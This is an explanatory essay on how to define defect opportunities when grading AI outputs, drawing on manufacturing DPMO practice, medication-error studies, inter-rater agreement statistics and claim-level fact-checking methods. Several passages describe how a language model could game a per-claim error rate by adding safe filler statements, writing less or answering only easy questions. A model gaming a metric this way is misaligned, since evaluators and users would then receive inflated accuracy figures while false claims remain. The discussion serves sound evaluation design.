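# What counts as a single defect opportunity when grading open-ended AI outputs

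## Defects, units and opportunities in manufacturing

Manufacturers use quality control to measure how often products fail to meet their requirements and to try to reduce those failures. Many factories report the result as defects per million opportunities, where an opportunity is one chance for something to go wrong. The figure makes sense only if someone can count the opportunities. This is feasible for a circuit board because the design fixes the number of parts and solder joints.

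People who evaluate AI systems want a similar figure, but it is harder to get. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes essays and answers medical questions. An agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, may work all day on one job. This work has no parts list, so graders have to choose what counts as one chance to fail, which could be a factual claim, a line in a marking scheme, a step or the whole answer. Their choice can change the reported error rate many times over, and sometimes changes which of two systems looks better. Manufacturers had the same problem with objects as simple as a resistor.

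### One inspection, four figures

A defect is one failure to meet one stated requirement. A unit is the item that an inspector examines as a whole, such as a circuit board or an invoice. An opportunity is one chance for a defect to occur within the unit, and the inspector judges and counts it once. A unit with at least one defect counts as one defective unit, even if it has ten defects.

*Using DPU, DPO, and DPMO to assess defects*, a help page from the statistical software company Minitab, gives the example of a printing business that takes custom stationery orders. An order can be incorrect, damaged or incomplete, or it can contain a typo, so each order has four defect opportunities. In a random sample of fifty orders, two are incomplete, three have typos, and one is both damaged and incorrect, which makes seven defects in six orders.

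| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that are defective | 6 / 50 | 12% |
| Defects per unit (DPU) | 7 / 50 | 0.14 |
| Defects per opportunity (DPO) | 7 / (50 × 4) | 0.035 |
| Defects per million opportunities (DPMO) | 0.035 × 1,000,000 | 35,000 |

The 12% and 3.5% figures describe the same fifty orders, but the first is a share of orders and the second is a share of opportunities. The two bases are easy to confuse, and Minitab confuses them in the last line of its own example, which states that producing a million orders at this rate would result in 35,000 defects. That is the number expected from a million opportunities. Since each order contains four opportunities, a million orders would yield 140,000 defects.

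The count of four also depends on a decision to treat typos as one opportunity per order, so an order with nine typos has one typo defect. The printer could just as well have made each line of text an opportunity, which would have changed both the numerator and the denominator.

Customers mostly care about the share of units with nothing wrong, which engineers call the yield. It can be estimated from DPU if the defects fall at random. Suppose a unit has *n* opportunities and each fails with probability *p*, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For large *n* and small *p* this is very nearly e^(−*np*), and *np* is simply the average number of defects per unit, so

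Yield ≈ e^(−DPU)

This is the probability of zero events under the Poisson distribution, the standard model of rare events scattered at random. FIU's *Six Sigma Measurements* (2012), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of five defects in 467 units, for a DPU of 0.0107 and a yield of 98.9%. For the stationery, the formula gives a yield of 86.9%, but 88% of the orders had no defect. The small gap comes largely from the one order that had two of the seven defects. The slides list randomly spread defects and independent process steps among the assumptions behind such figures. When defects cluster in the same units, the true yield is higher than the formula gives, sometimes by a lot.

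A product can have both a low DPMO and a poor yield. Charles-Henri Mangin, president of CEERIS International, gives an example from around 2000 in *DPMO*. A sample of 1,080 circuit boards, each with 5,314 opportunities, had 294 defects. That is 51 DPMO, which he considers world-class, but the calculated yield is 76.2%, meaning that almost one board in four would have had a defect before any touch-up. Mangin considers the yield misleading because it penalises a factory for making complicated boards, though a buyer might reasonably consider the DPMO the misleading figure.

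### Why anyone counts opportunities

DPU is enough for tracking one product over time, but comparing simple work with complex work is harder. iSixSigma, a website for quality practitioners, gives the example of two managers. Herman's group matches supplier invoices to purchase orders, and about 5% of its work contains errors. Gary's group gathers large amounts of data and reports it in several formats to local, state and federal agencies, and about 20% of its work needs redoing. Most companies would ask Gary why his department can't perform like Herman's, but Gary's group is "ten times more error free" when the comparison accounts for how many things can go wrong in each group's work. When a company looks only at the percentages, its shrewder managers learn to move to the simple processes.

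The article gives no opportunity counts, but their ratio can be worked out roughly. If the two percentages are treated as defects per unit, a tenfold advantage for Gary requires that one of his reports contain forty times as many opportunities as one of Herman's invoices. That ratio may well be right for a government filing, but someone who counted only four times as many opportunities would have found the two groups equally good.

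iSixSigma is frank about how rough the method is. The article doubts that anyone will ever quantify complexity exactly, and allows a simple count as an estimate only on the assumption that all characteristics are "independent and mutually exclusive". Read strictly, the phrase contradicts itself: if one event rules out another, the two are not independent. What the method needs is that passing or failing one check should not change the odds on the next, and that a single fault should not turn up under two headings. The article also advises against counting opportunities at all unless the aim is to compare unlike goods or services. A team that wants to know whether its own process is improving can do without.

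The comparison can reverse a ranking as well as inflate a number. *Six Sigma*, a web page by the consultancy World Class Manufacturing, compares ball bearings with coiled springs at a factory that tests 2,000 of each. Each bearing has four requirements (diameter, weight, roundness and hardness), and each spring has twelve.

| | Bearings | Coils |
|---|---|---|
| Units rejected | 4 | 8 |
| Defects | 7 | 8 |
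| Opportunities per unit | 4 | 12 |
| Defective units per million | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| DPMO | 875 | 333 |

The coils have more rejected units, but the bearings have a higher DPMO. Both calculations are correct. A customer who orders 2,000 of each will throw away more coils, while an engineer looking for the process that fails most often per check should examine the bearings.

The reversal holds under some other ways of counting opportunities. Six of the coil's twelve opportunities come from two tests, extension and compression, each repeated at three temperatures. Counting each test once would leave eight opportunities and raise the coils to 500 DPMO, still below the bearings. The order would flip back only at four opportunities per coil, which gives 1,000 DPMO. The bearings' requirements are not independent. As World Class Manufacturing points out, too soft an alloy can make a bearing fail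 on both roundness and hardness, and perhaps on weight too. Three of the four rejected bearings failed on both diameter and weight, which is unlikely to be a coincidence in a solid ball. Treating those two requirements as one would give the bearings four defects in 6,000 opportunities, or 667 DPMO. The coils would still have the lower rate, but a change like this could reverse a closer ranking.

### Harry's resistor

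Mikel Harry helped develop Six Sigma, the quality programme that Motorola started in the 1980s. In a column for iSixSigma, he describes how a manager can improve a defect rate without improving anything else.

A resistor has two leads, the wires that pass through holes in a circuit board, and solder fixes each lead on the top and bottom of the board. The pull-strength requirement is that each lead's connection must hold when a tester pulls on it. If one lead holds and the other fails, there is one defect in two opportunities, so the defects per opportunity (DPO) is 1/2, or 0.50.

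Counting the four solder joints, two on top and two underneath, as the opportunities gives a DPO of 1/4, or 0.25. Adding the two leads makes six opportunities, and adding the two holes makes eight, which lowers the DPO to 1/8, or 0.125. That is a quarter of the original figure, although the resistor is still half loose. Harry calls this "denominator management".

His remedy is to start from the ways in which a unit can fail. Each unit has some number of defect modes, and each mode has some number of active chances to occur. The total number of opportunities is the sum of those chances over all the modes:

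O = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_Y

where Y is the number of modes and each x is the number of active chances for one of them. The resistor has one mode under test, failure of the pull test, with two chances, so O is 2. The holes drop out because no one pulled on a hole. The joints do not count separately because the test gives one result per lead.

In another iSixSigma column, Harry adds that each opportunity contributes 1 to the denominator and either 0 or 1 to the numerator. Five opportunities that all fail give 5/5, so DPO can never exceed 100%. An inspector who finds two faults at one opportunity may therefore record only one defect. Both faults can be counted only if they were defined as separate opportunities before the inspection began.

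Someone still has to list the modes, and different lists can be equally valid. IPC (2004), the trade association that sets standards for the electronics industry, counts each component as one opportunity however many leads it has. Its 2006 companion standard adds one opportunity per component for correct placement and one for each point where the component makes an electrical connection. Under these rules the resistor has four opportunities, so one bad joint gives a DPO of 1/4. That figure, which Harry calls wrong, is legitimate here because a damaged part, a misplaced part and a bad joint are different failures, and an inspector looks for each of them. IPC also wants a separate DPMO for each category. The resistor's DPO for connections alone is again 1/2.

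The electronics industry needed such rules because its early figures were inconsistent. When factories began to measure DPMO in the early 1990s, Mangin recalls, some counted parts, some counted leads and some counted both; a few added vias, the plated holes that link a board's layers. A factory could also count only the defects found at electrical test, leaving out those that workers had already repaired. On Mangin's own board, the 5,314 opportunities are components plus leads. At 4.4 leads per component, that makes roughly 984 components and 4,330 leads. The same 294 defects come to 51 DPMO if both are counted, about 63 if only leads are counted and about 277 if only components are counted. DPU is the same in all three cases, so the yield calculated from it stays at 76.2%.

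Some of the standard's rules look arbitrary, and they have to be, because their value comes from everyone following the same ones. For example, a component with the wrong dimensions and a badly flawed surface has one component defect, and the bare board counts as a component but a dot of glue does not. Even with these rules, IPC cautions users about comparing one manufacturer's index with another's, because assemblies differ in complexity. This caution is striking because DPMO counts opportunities to account for those differences.

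### Chances that nobody inspected

Harry's formula counts only *active* opportunities. According to the second iSixSigma column, an opportunity is passive when a process creates it and becomes active when someone checks whether it meets the standard.

The restriction prevents unchecked requirements from lowering DPMO. Suppose the stationery printer adds ten more requirements to every order (the right shade of ink, a straight margin and so on) and never checks any of them. Each order now has fourteen opportunities, so the seven known defects are divided by 700 instead of 200, and DPMO falls from 35,000 to 10,000 because every unchecked requirement counts as a pass. IPC prevents the same problem by counting opportunities only on inspected boards, though it also has to assume that inspectors catch every defect.

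The iSixSigma article about Herman and Gary objects to Harry's definition. Motorola often presented its "Bandit" line, which made pagers in Boynton Beach, Florida, as a model of what Six Sigma could do, and emphasized that the pagers went to customers without any test or inspection. The article argues that, under Harry's definition, a line without inspection has no active opportunities and therefore no sigma level, so nobody can compare it with another process or learn from it. The article concludes that the definition cannot be correct, but offers no alternative.

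The objection works against the definition as an account of what an opportunity is, since a pager can fail whether or not anyone tests it. Harry's restriction holds up better as a rule for reporting, because a line that inspects nothing has no measured defect rate. Customer complaints would supply some defects to count, but dividing them by the number of pagers sold assumes that every customer who doesn't complain has a working pager.

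The restriction excludes untested opportunities but still allows trivial ones. If the stationery printer actually checked ten things that never go wrong, all ten would be active, and DPMO would still fall to 10,000. World Class Manufacturing limits opportunities to criteria that matter to the customer, which helps a little, but customers value many things that never fail. A plain count also doesn't distinguish a typo from a ruined order, a problem that some inspectors handle with demerit points.

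### Language models as a production line

Six Sigma's target is 3.4 defects per million opportunities (DPMO). The name refers to a process whose average is six standard deviations from the nearest tolerance limit. By convention, the average is allowed to drift 1.5 standard deviations toward that limit, which leaves 4.5, and about 3.4 per million of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. Without the drift, the figure would be about two per billion.

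Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply this target to language models in *The Six Sigma Agent*. The work comes from Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. Each opportunity is an "atomic action", a piece of work that can't usefully be split further, can be objectively checked for correctness, and has only one right output for a given input. A defect is a wrong output. The system divides a task into atomic actions, gives each action to several models, and takes the answer that most of them agree on. If each model is wrong on 5% of actions and the errors are independent, a vote among five is wrong 0.11% of the time. Patel and colleagues report reaching 3.4 DPMO by adding voters, up to thirteen, when the first votes disagree. They tested the system on financial documents, customer-support routing and contracts, and report a 14,700-fold gain in reliability, which is the ratio of 50,000 DPMO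 (the original 5%) to 3.4.

Redundancy of this kind can reduce errors. The unit of measurement is less reliable, because the planning module that divides up the task also sets the denominator. Suppose ten in a thousand contract reviews are wrong, each because of one bad action. If the planner divides each review into 50 actions, the defect rate is 200 DPMO. If it divides each into 200 actions, the rate falls to 50 DPMO, though the client still has ten bad reviews. It is also doubtful that the errors are independent. Patel and colleagues justify this assumption by the use of different random seeds and sampling settings, and they also analyse correlated errors. Several models that read the same ambiguous clause may well misread it in the same way, just as a part made from a soft alloy can fail several tests for the same reason.

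The requirement of a single right output excludes much more. Routing a support ticket meets it, because the ticket has a correct department. An essay contains few or no atomic actions in this sense, because neither the essay nor most of its sentences have a unique correct version.

*Six-sigma Quality Management of Additive Manufacturing* (2026) deals with industrial 3D printing, where a factory may make only a few parts from any one design. Six Sigma relies on large numbers of parts from the same design to establish how much a process varies, so its usual methods are of limited use there. Each essay an AI model writes is similarly one of a kind, with its own length, claims and number of chances to go wrong.

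## When something in an AI output counts as one opportunity

An essay has no fixed list of parts, so a grader could count its paragraphs, sentences, facts or words. In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege explained why we have to choose what to count before we count it. If he hands someone a stone and asks for its weight, the question is complete, but if he hands over a pack of playing cards and asks for the number, the other person can't tell whether he means cards, complete packs or points in the game of skat. The *Iliad* is one poem, 24 books or a great many verses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege (1848—1925)* notes that one standard deck is 52 cards and that each card is a multitude of atoms.

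Frege concluded that a statement of number is about a concept. Someone looking at a body of soldiers can truthfully count four companies or 500 men, depending on whether the concept is "company" or "man". So "How many errors are in this essay?" has no answer until someone names the kind of error, such as false claims, misspelt words or ignored instructions. A count of zero needs a concept too. Frege's example is "Venus has no moons", which means that nothing falls under the concept "moon of Venus". Similarly, "no errors" may mean only that an essay has no false claims, even though its author ignored half the instructions.

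The grader can choose which concept to count, but that concept then determines the total. Two people who count misspelt words with the same dictionary should get the same number. Some concepts, however, give no total. Frege held that a countable concept must mark off whatever falls under it and must not allow arbitrary division. Half a syllable is not a syllable, so we can count syllables. Every piece of a red cloth is red, however we cut it, so there is no finite number of red things in it. Many complaints about writing, such as that it is dull or condescending, are more like "red" in this respect.

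### Five conditions

A defect rate needs more than a countable concept, because its denominator has to include the things that went right. An opportunity in a text should meet five conditions:

- There is a requirement that it can meet or fail to meet.
- A grader can find it without knowing whether it failed.
- The grader judges it once, as a pass or a fail.
- It does not overlap another opportunity.
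- Different graders find the same ones.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a language model for a one-page leaflet for adults who take 500 mg paracetamol tablets. The pharmacist requires it to state the daily limit (eight tablets), warn against taking other products that contain paracetamol, and use plain language.

Many criticisms of an output don't count as defects because they don't correspond to any requirement. If the pharmacist didn't ask for the drug's history, leaving it out is not a defect, just as nobody had a pull test for the holes around Harry's resistor. Evaluators often require truth without saying so, but some tasks, such as writing a bedtime story, don't require every sentence to be true.

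Identifying opportunities before knowing the results is much harder with text than with circuit boards. A solder joint is on the drawing before anyone tests it, whereas a reader often notices a claim only because something about it seems wrong. Translation companies and researchers grade in roughly this way. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) studies a scheme in which annotators select each faulty stretch of a translation and record its category and severity. This gives defects per passage but not defects per opportunity (DPO), because nobody has divided the satisfactory parts of the passage into chances to fail. Dividing by the number of words would produce a rate, but the words in a translation don't correspond to opportunities to leave something out. To calculate a true DPO, a grader has to list the opportunities before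 judging them, and it helps if different people do the two jobs.

A single verdict causes trouble when it covers too much text. "Take no more than eight tablets a day, with or without alcohol" contains a correct limit and poor advice about alcohol. A grader who treats the sentence as one opportunity must either fail the correct limit along with the advice or overlook the poor advice. When graders often want to answer "partly", the opportunity probably contains more than one requirement.

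Two checks overlap when the same fact decides both. If a grader checks each claim and then checks whether each paragraph is accurate, one wrong dose causes two failures. To distinguish overlap from two faults that tend to occur together, a grader can ask whether an editor could correct one and leave the other wrong. If so, they are separate opportunities, even if they usually occur together for the same reason.

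Agreement among graders is the easiest condition to meet with a useless unit. Two people will almost always count the same number of sentences in a leaflet, but a sentence may contain six facts or none, so that denominator has little to do with the number of chances for error. In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, Klaus Krippendorff (2014) warns researchers who analyse texts and broadcasts that units such as book pages or 30-second intervals are easy to count and seem objective but can produce meaningless data.

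### Opportunities from the task and from the output

The task sets some opportunities, which are the same for every output. The pharmacist made three requirements, so every model's leaflet has three of these. Other opportunities depend on what the model writes. If truth is a requirement, each factual claim in the leaflet is an opportunity for a defect, and one model's leaflet may contain ten claims while another's contains forty.

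A model can therefore change its own number of opportunities. Suppose a leaflet has ten claims and two are false, an error rate of 20%. If the model adds thirty safe statements, such as that people usually swallow tablets with water, the rate falls to 5%, but the patient still reads both false claims. The stationery printer's ten unnecessary checks had a similar effect, but here the system being tested increases the denominator itself, and a developer who trains it to lower the rate will reward it for adding unnecessary statements.

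A model can also lower its error rate by writing less. A leaflet of one true sentence has an error rate of zero. So does a leaflet in which the model replaces "the limit is eight tablets a day" with "keep to the limit your pharmacist gives you", which is advice and makes no claim about the limit. The number of claims counted can also change with the wording alone, depending on how the grader extracts claims from sentences.

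The rate per claim is still useful for judging how far to trust a statement picked from the text. Comparing two systems also requires at least the number of claims and the number of false claims per response. Opportunities fixed by the task make the comparison fairer because they are the same for both systems, but they miss whatever a model adds unasked. For example, a leaflet could meet all three of the pharmacist's requirements and still contain twenty false statements about side effects.

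Adding the two kinds of opportunity together is usually a mistake. Suppose a leaflet lacks the required warning, one of three items on the pharmacist's list, and two of its forty claims are false. The pooled defect rate is 3 in 43, or 7%, which hides the fact that the leaflet failed a third of the list.

### Missed and extra doses

Hospital researchers pool opportunities that exist in advance with those a nurse creates, and this works on a ward. In the standard method for studying medication errors, an observer follows a nurse, notes every dose, and then compares the notes with the prescriptions. Each prescribed dose is an opportunity that exists before the nurse arrives. The nurse can create another by giving a dose that nobody ordered.

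Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues (2013), in *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, reviewed 66 studies of these errors. In 52 of them, the researchers divided the number of errors by the "total opportunity for errors", which is the number of doses ordered plus the number of unordered doses given. Adding doses given to doses omitted produces the same total, because a nurse either gives or omits each ordered dose.

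For example, suppose doctors order 100 doses, of which nurses give 90 and omit 10. Three of the 90 are the wrong strength, and the nurses also give two doses that nobody ordered. The total opportunity for errors is 102, which is the 100 doses ordered plus the 2 unordered, or the 92 given plus the 10 omitted. There are 15 errors, for a rate of 14.7%. Dividing by only the 92 doses given raises the rate to 16.3% if omissions are counted as errors and lowers it to 5.4% if they aren't.

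In the published studies the difference looks larger. Berdot and colleagues found a median error rate of 10.5% in 34 cross-sectional studies that used total opportunities, against 19.7% in 12 that used doses observed. Both figures leave out doses given at the wrong time. The studies covered different hospitals and defined errors differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the denominator. The denominators were also poorly labelled. Of 23 publications that reported using doses observed, nine had used total opportunities, according to the replies Berdot and colleagues received when they contacted the authors. Five confirmed that they had used doses observed, and nine did not answer.

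Error rates with the same denominator may not be comparable, because their numerators can differ. *Observational study on medication administration errors at a University Hospital in Brazil* counts doses with one or more errors. *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, a review that converted other studies' figures to total opportunities where possible, counts total errors. A dose that is both the wrong drug and wrongly prepared counts once in the Brazilian study and twice in the review. Berdot and colleagues capped the rate at 100% for two studies in their review that had more errors than observations.

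iSixSigma's rule is that an opportunity holds at most one defect, so no cap should be necessary. A dose that can have more than one error is really a unit containing several opportunities. Berdot and colleagues classify errors into nine types, including omission, wrong dose and wrong preparation, and also calculate a rate for each type. They recommend that researchers report both the number of doses with at least one error and the number of errors of each type.

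Pooling is reasonably safe on a ward because an unordered dose is always an error, so a nurse can't improve the rate by handing out extra pills. But an unrequested claim in a leaflet may well be true, so a model can improve its rate by adding claims that are likely to pass.

### Questions that a model declines to answer

A model that says it doesn't know has omitted an answer and avoided a possible falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two follow from them.

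| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Questions without a right answer | 78% | 76% |

The task sets the opportunities, one per question. Whether declining to answer is a defect depends on the requirement, and changing the requirement can reverse the ranking of two models on the same questions and responses. If the model must supply the right answer, declining is a defect, and o4-mini does slightly better, with a defect rate of 76% against 78% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. If the model only has to avoid wrong answers, declining is a pass, and gpt-5-thinking-mini does far better, with 26% against 75% for o4-mini.

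Dividing only by the questions answered treats each answer as an opportunity that the model created. The newer model still does better, but its error rate rises from 26% to 54% (26 out of 48), and the older model's rate is only 1.4 times as high instead of nearly three times. The two models also answered different questions. The newer one answered only 48% of the test and presumably declined many of the questions it found hardest, so its error rate depends on both its knowledge and how selectively it answers. A model could lower this rate further by answering only the easiest question on the test.

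OpenAI argues that errors are worse than abstentions and that scoring by accuracy alone encourages guessing. In its example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. Over 365 such questions, a model that guesses can expect one right answer and 364 wrong ones, which would put it one point ahead of a model that declined them all.

An evaluator can avoid most of the ambiguity by publishing all three shares. In longer texts, the same choice arises within a single response. If the model writes in the leaflet that it could not confirm the daily limit, it has made no claim about the limit to mark false, but it has still failed to supply something the pharmacist required.

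### Five hard cases

A grader must be able to identify an opportunity without knowing whether it failed, and this condition settles most of the difficult cases. The grader can count the passes they would record if the model got everything right. The number of opportunities must stay the same when the model gets something wrong.

| Fault in the leaflet | Opportunities | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| No warning about other products that contain paracetamol | 1 | 1 |
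| A limit of "ten tablets a day", stated five times | 1 | 1 |
| The wrong tablet strength, with three false conclusions | 4 | 4 |
| "At most eight tablets a day" and "up to twelve tablets a day" | 2 | 1 |
| Medical jargon throughout | 1 | 1 |

The missing warning is a defect because the pharmacist required it. Without that requirement, its absence would not count as a defect, since every leaflet leaves out countless things. A grader who checks only what the model wrote will never find the omission. Omissions are harder to grade when they seem serious but nobody listed the missing item, such as advice to get help after an overdose even if the patient feels well. A grader who marks down one leaflet for lacking this advice has created an opportunity only because that leaflet failed. The fair course is to add the advice to the list of requirements and regrade every leaflet, including the ones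 that have it.

A wrong limit stated five times is one defect. If the model had stated the correct limit five times, a grader should record one correct claim, because otherwise repetition would add four passes to the score. One look at a reference book settles all five statements, so they must get the same verdict. Any of the five could mislead a patient who reads only that part, and an editor would have to change them all, but this affects the count only when the places themselves are part of the task. If a pharmacist supplies a form with a box for the limit on each of five pages, each box is a separate opportunity.

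In the third case, the model writes that each tablet contains 250 mg instead of 500 mg. It concludes that a one-gram dose is four tablets, that the daily limit is sixteen tablets, and that a pack of 32 lasts two days at the full dose. The correct figures are two tablets, eight tablets and four days. If all four claims had been right, a grader would have recorded four correct claims, because each gives the patient different information, so four wrong claims count as four defects. Some of the claims could also be right while others are wrong, since a model might misstate the strength and still copy the correct daily limit from the packet.

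One underlying mistake and four false claims can both be correct counts for the same leaflet. A developer might object that counting the claims punishes the model four times for one mistake. Counting underlying mistakes is legitimate and useful for repairs, but it doesn't measure how many false claims the leaflet contains. The underlying mistake is easy to find here, but much harder to find in a long agent task.

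The contradiction is one defect if the grader checks every claim for truth. Two contradictory sentences can't both be true, so the grader has already counted at least one false claim, here the limit of twelve. Adding another defect for inconsistency would count the same fault twice. Correcting the false sentence always removes the contradiction. An editor could also remove it by changing eight to twelve, but that would make the leaflet more dangerous because both sentences would then give the wrong limit.

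Sometimes a grader can't check the claims in an output, as in a novel where a character is an only child in one chapter and has a sister in another. Consistency should then count as a separate opportunity, once per response. Counting every pair of statements would give 190 opportunities for twenty statements and 780 for forty, and nearly all of them would be passes.

Jargon, like Frege's "red", doesn't divide into definite units. The leaflet is too technical, and so are its paragraphs, its sentences and many of its phrases, so the number of faults depends on how the grader divides the text. The pharmacist's requirement applies to the leaflet as a whole, which has definite boundaries, so there is one opportunity. In a conversation, each message could reasonably count as one. Counting this way loses information, since a leaflet with one technical paragraph may score the same as one that is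 technical throughout. A grader who wants to record the extent of the jargon should use a scale and keep it separate from the defect count.

### Do graders find the same units?

Written rules don't ensure that graders find the same things, so evaluators measure it. The usual statistics measure agreement on labels. In a survey of these measures, James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two people with what they would reach by chance:

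κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose the graders check the same 100 claims, each marks 90 as true, and they give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82% of the claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

The calculation depends on both graders judging the same 100 claims. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rules out kappa when people mark errors freely in a text, because the number and position of their marks can differ. Calculating the share of items on which such graders agree requires first deciding what counts as an item, particularly in the parts that neither grader marked. A defect rate requires the same decision, because its denominator is the number of items.

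Comparing two graders' totals doesn't help much in checking whether they counted the same errors, because graders who each report six may have found twelve different ones. Krippendorff criticises a 1950 coefficient for measuring whether two observers found the same number of units while leaving open what they counted.

His own approach treats a text as a line with a length. Each observer divides the line into segments, decides which segments are relevant units and which are gaps, and gives each unit a label or a value. The coefficients all have the form

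α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

In Krippendorff's worked example, two observers mark units on a line 76 positions long. Both mark 30 of the positions, both leave 20 blank, and on each of the remaining 26 only one observer marks a unit. The observed disagreement is 26/76, or 0.342, and the expected disagreement is 0.516, which gives an alpha of 0.337 for telling units from gaps. On the stretches that both observers marked, agreement on the values is 0.459 if the values are unordered categories and 0.744 if they are points on a scale, where 1 and 2 differ only slightly. Reporting only the 0.744 would hide how often the observers disagreed about whether there was anything to rate.

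The coefficient that gave 0.337 compares positions, so two graders who mark the same ten words count as agreeing perfectly even if one records a single error and the other records three adjoining ones. Krippendorff offers another coefficient that compares whole units, and it gives 0.515 for the same example when the values are ignored. An evaluator who wants a denominator needs this second kind, because the rate is calculated from the number of units. A third measure, gamma, is based on the best match between two people's units and allows for differences in position and label. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators*, it is undefined when either person has marked nothing, which will happen often if the outputs are good.

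Agreement between professional translation annotators can be low. Almaghout and colleagues compared annotators who had marked errors in the same English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. When a single shared character was enough for two marked errors to match, the F1 score was 0.51, which is what two annotators would get if they each marked 100 errors and 51 matched. When the annotators also had to choose the same category, the score was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.36 for omissions, where the source text shows what should be there. It was 0.08 for inconsistency and zero for register (the level of formality).

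The low scores partly reflect how rare those categories were, and may partly come from annotators labelling the same problem differently. They also fit the hard cases above, since two annotators who notice the same contradiction can mark different sentences, and an unsuitable level of formality has no natural place to mark. The annotators also agreed poorly on which passages were free of errors, with an F1 score of only 0.10. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to long passages and differing opinions about minor faults. So even the share of defective units, which doesn't depend on locating or counting errors, can vary a good deal with the choice of annotator.

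Language models did somewhat worse as annotators, scoring 0.39 to 0.44 for overlap with human marks. At least 80% of the character positions they gave for errors did not match the words they quoted, so the researchers searched for those words and used the first match. If a wrong figure appears five times, this method puts the error at the first occurrence, even if the model was quoting a later one.

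An evaluator can avoid the disagreement by having one person divide the text and giving every grader the same list. The evaluator can then calculate kappa as usual, and it will probably be fairly high. But it measures only how well the graders agree about that list, and another person might have divided the text into twice as many pieces. To find out how much the defect rate depends on the list, the evaluator would need at least two people to draw up lists independently and would have to calculate the rate from each list.

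## Counting factual claims

Most automatic fact-checkers for long answers use a method called decompose-then-verify. A program first splits the answer into short claims that should each be true or false on their own. It rewrites any claim that needs the surrounding text to be understood, so "It has a population of 64.5 million" becomes "France has a population of 64.5 million". Then it searches an encyclopedia or the web for evidence on each claim and asks a language model whether the evidence supports it. Finally, it divides the number of supported claims by the total. Subtracting that fraction from one gives the defect rate, with each claim counted as one defect opportunity.

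A language model usually splits the text into claims too, so the number of claims in the denominator depends on that model and its prompt. Several research groups have given the same text to different splitters to see how much the result changes.

### FActScore and its successors

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for long texts by language models in *FActScore*. They asked models to write biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Their unit is the "atomic fact", a short sentence with one piece of information. If an answer contains *n* atomic facts and the source supports *S* of them, the answer's score is *S*/*n*. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers.

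FActScore counts individual facts instead of sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. In the paper's example, 66.7% of the facts in one biography are supported and 10% in another, while earlier all-or-nothing methods would have given both a score of zero.

Human annotators gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These scores also depend on how irrelevant facts are counted. Annotators could label each fact supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and the published scores include irrelevant facts in the total but not among the supported ones. Excluding them from the total would raise ChatGPT to about 65% and PerplexityAI to about 85%, roughly halving PerplexityAI's error rate, but the ranking would stay the same. Some of the irrelevant facts depended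 on an earlier unsupported statement, while others came from search results that PerplexityAI had copied and that had little to do with the person.

Min and colleagues assume that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. SAFE (2024) changed this design by adding the step that makes each claim understandable on its own and by searching Google instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps their dates and other modifiers attached.

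*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that sources agree. Its program calculates the probability that a claim is true from all the passages that support or contradict it. In the paper's example, a claim that one passage supports and another contradicts has a probability of 0.32 and fails. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59, and the claim passes. None of these systems has become the standard, and researchers still test new ones on the ChatGPT biographies from 2023.

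### One wrong year

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three ways of splitting a two-sentence text. The first sentence says that France is in Europe. The second says that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments.

RefChecker, an earlier system, breaks text into triples of a subject, a relation and an object. From a passage about France, it extracts four: France is in Europe, France has a population of 64.5 million, that population dates from 2026, and it excludes overseas departments. VeriScore keeps each sentence whole and gets two claims. TriQua also extracts two facts, but it attaches the date and the exclusion to the population figure as "qualifiers". Each base fact and each qualifier counts as one unit, which makes four.

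| Scheme | Opportunities | Only the year is wrong | Only the population is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker (separate triples) | 4 | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% |
| VeriScore (whole claims) | 2 | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| TriQua (base facts and qualifiers) | 4 | 1/4 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |

If only the year is wrong, there is one defect under every scheme, and the error rate is 25% or 50% depending on the denominator. If the population figure is wrong, the number of defects also depends on the scheme. RefChecker's last two triples repeat the figure, so a strict checker would fail three triples out of four. TriQua's checker marks the incorrect words and fails only the units that contain them, so the date and the exclusion still pass, even though they describe a false number. Changing one number would fix all three of RefChecker's failed triples, which suggests that they overlap and that one defect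 is the better count.

The 25% rate for RefChecker also depends on the triple "France has a population of 64.5 million" passing. The triple omits the fact that this figure excludes the overseas departments, so a checker might compare it with a total that includes them and fail it too, raising the rate to 50%.

In practice, splitting text into triples can produce fewer units than splitting it into whole claims, even though it produced twice as many in the example. From 157 biographies, RefChecker extracted 3,253 triples and VeriScore extracted 3,567 claims. From 200 long answers on a wider range of subjects, RefChecker extracted 5,198 triples and VeriScore extracted 10,686 claims. So there is no fixed factor for converting one scheme's error rate into another's.

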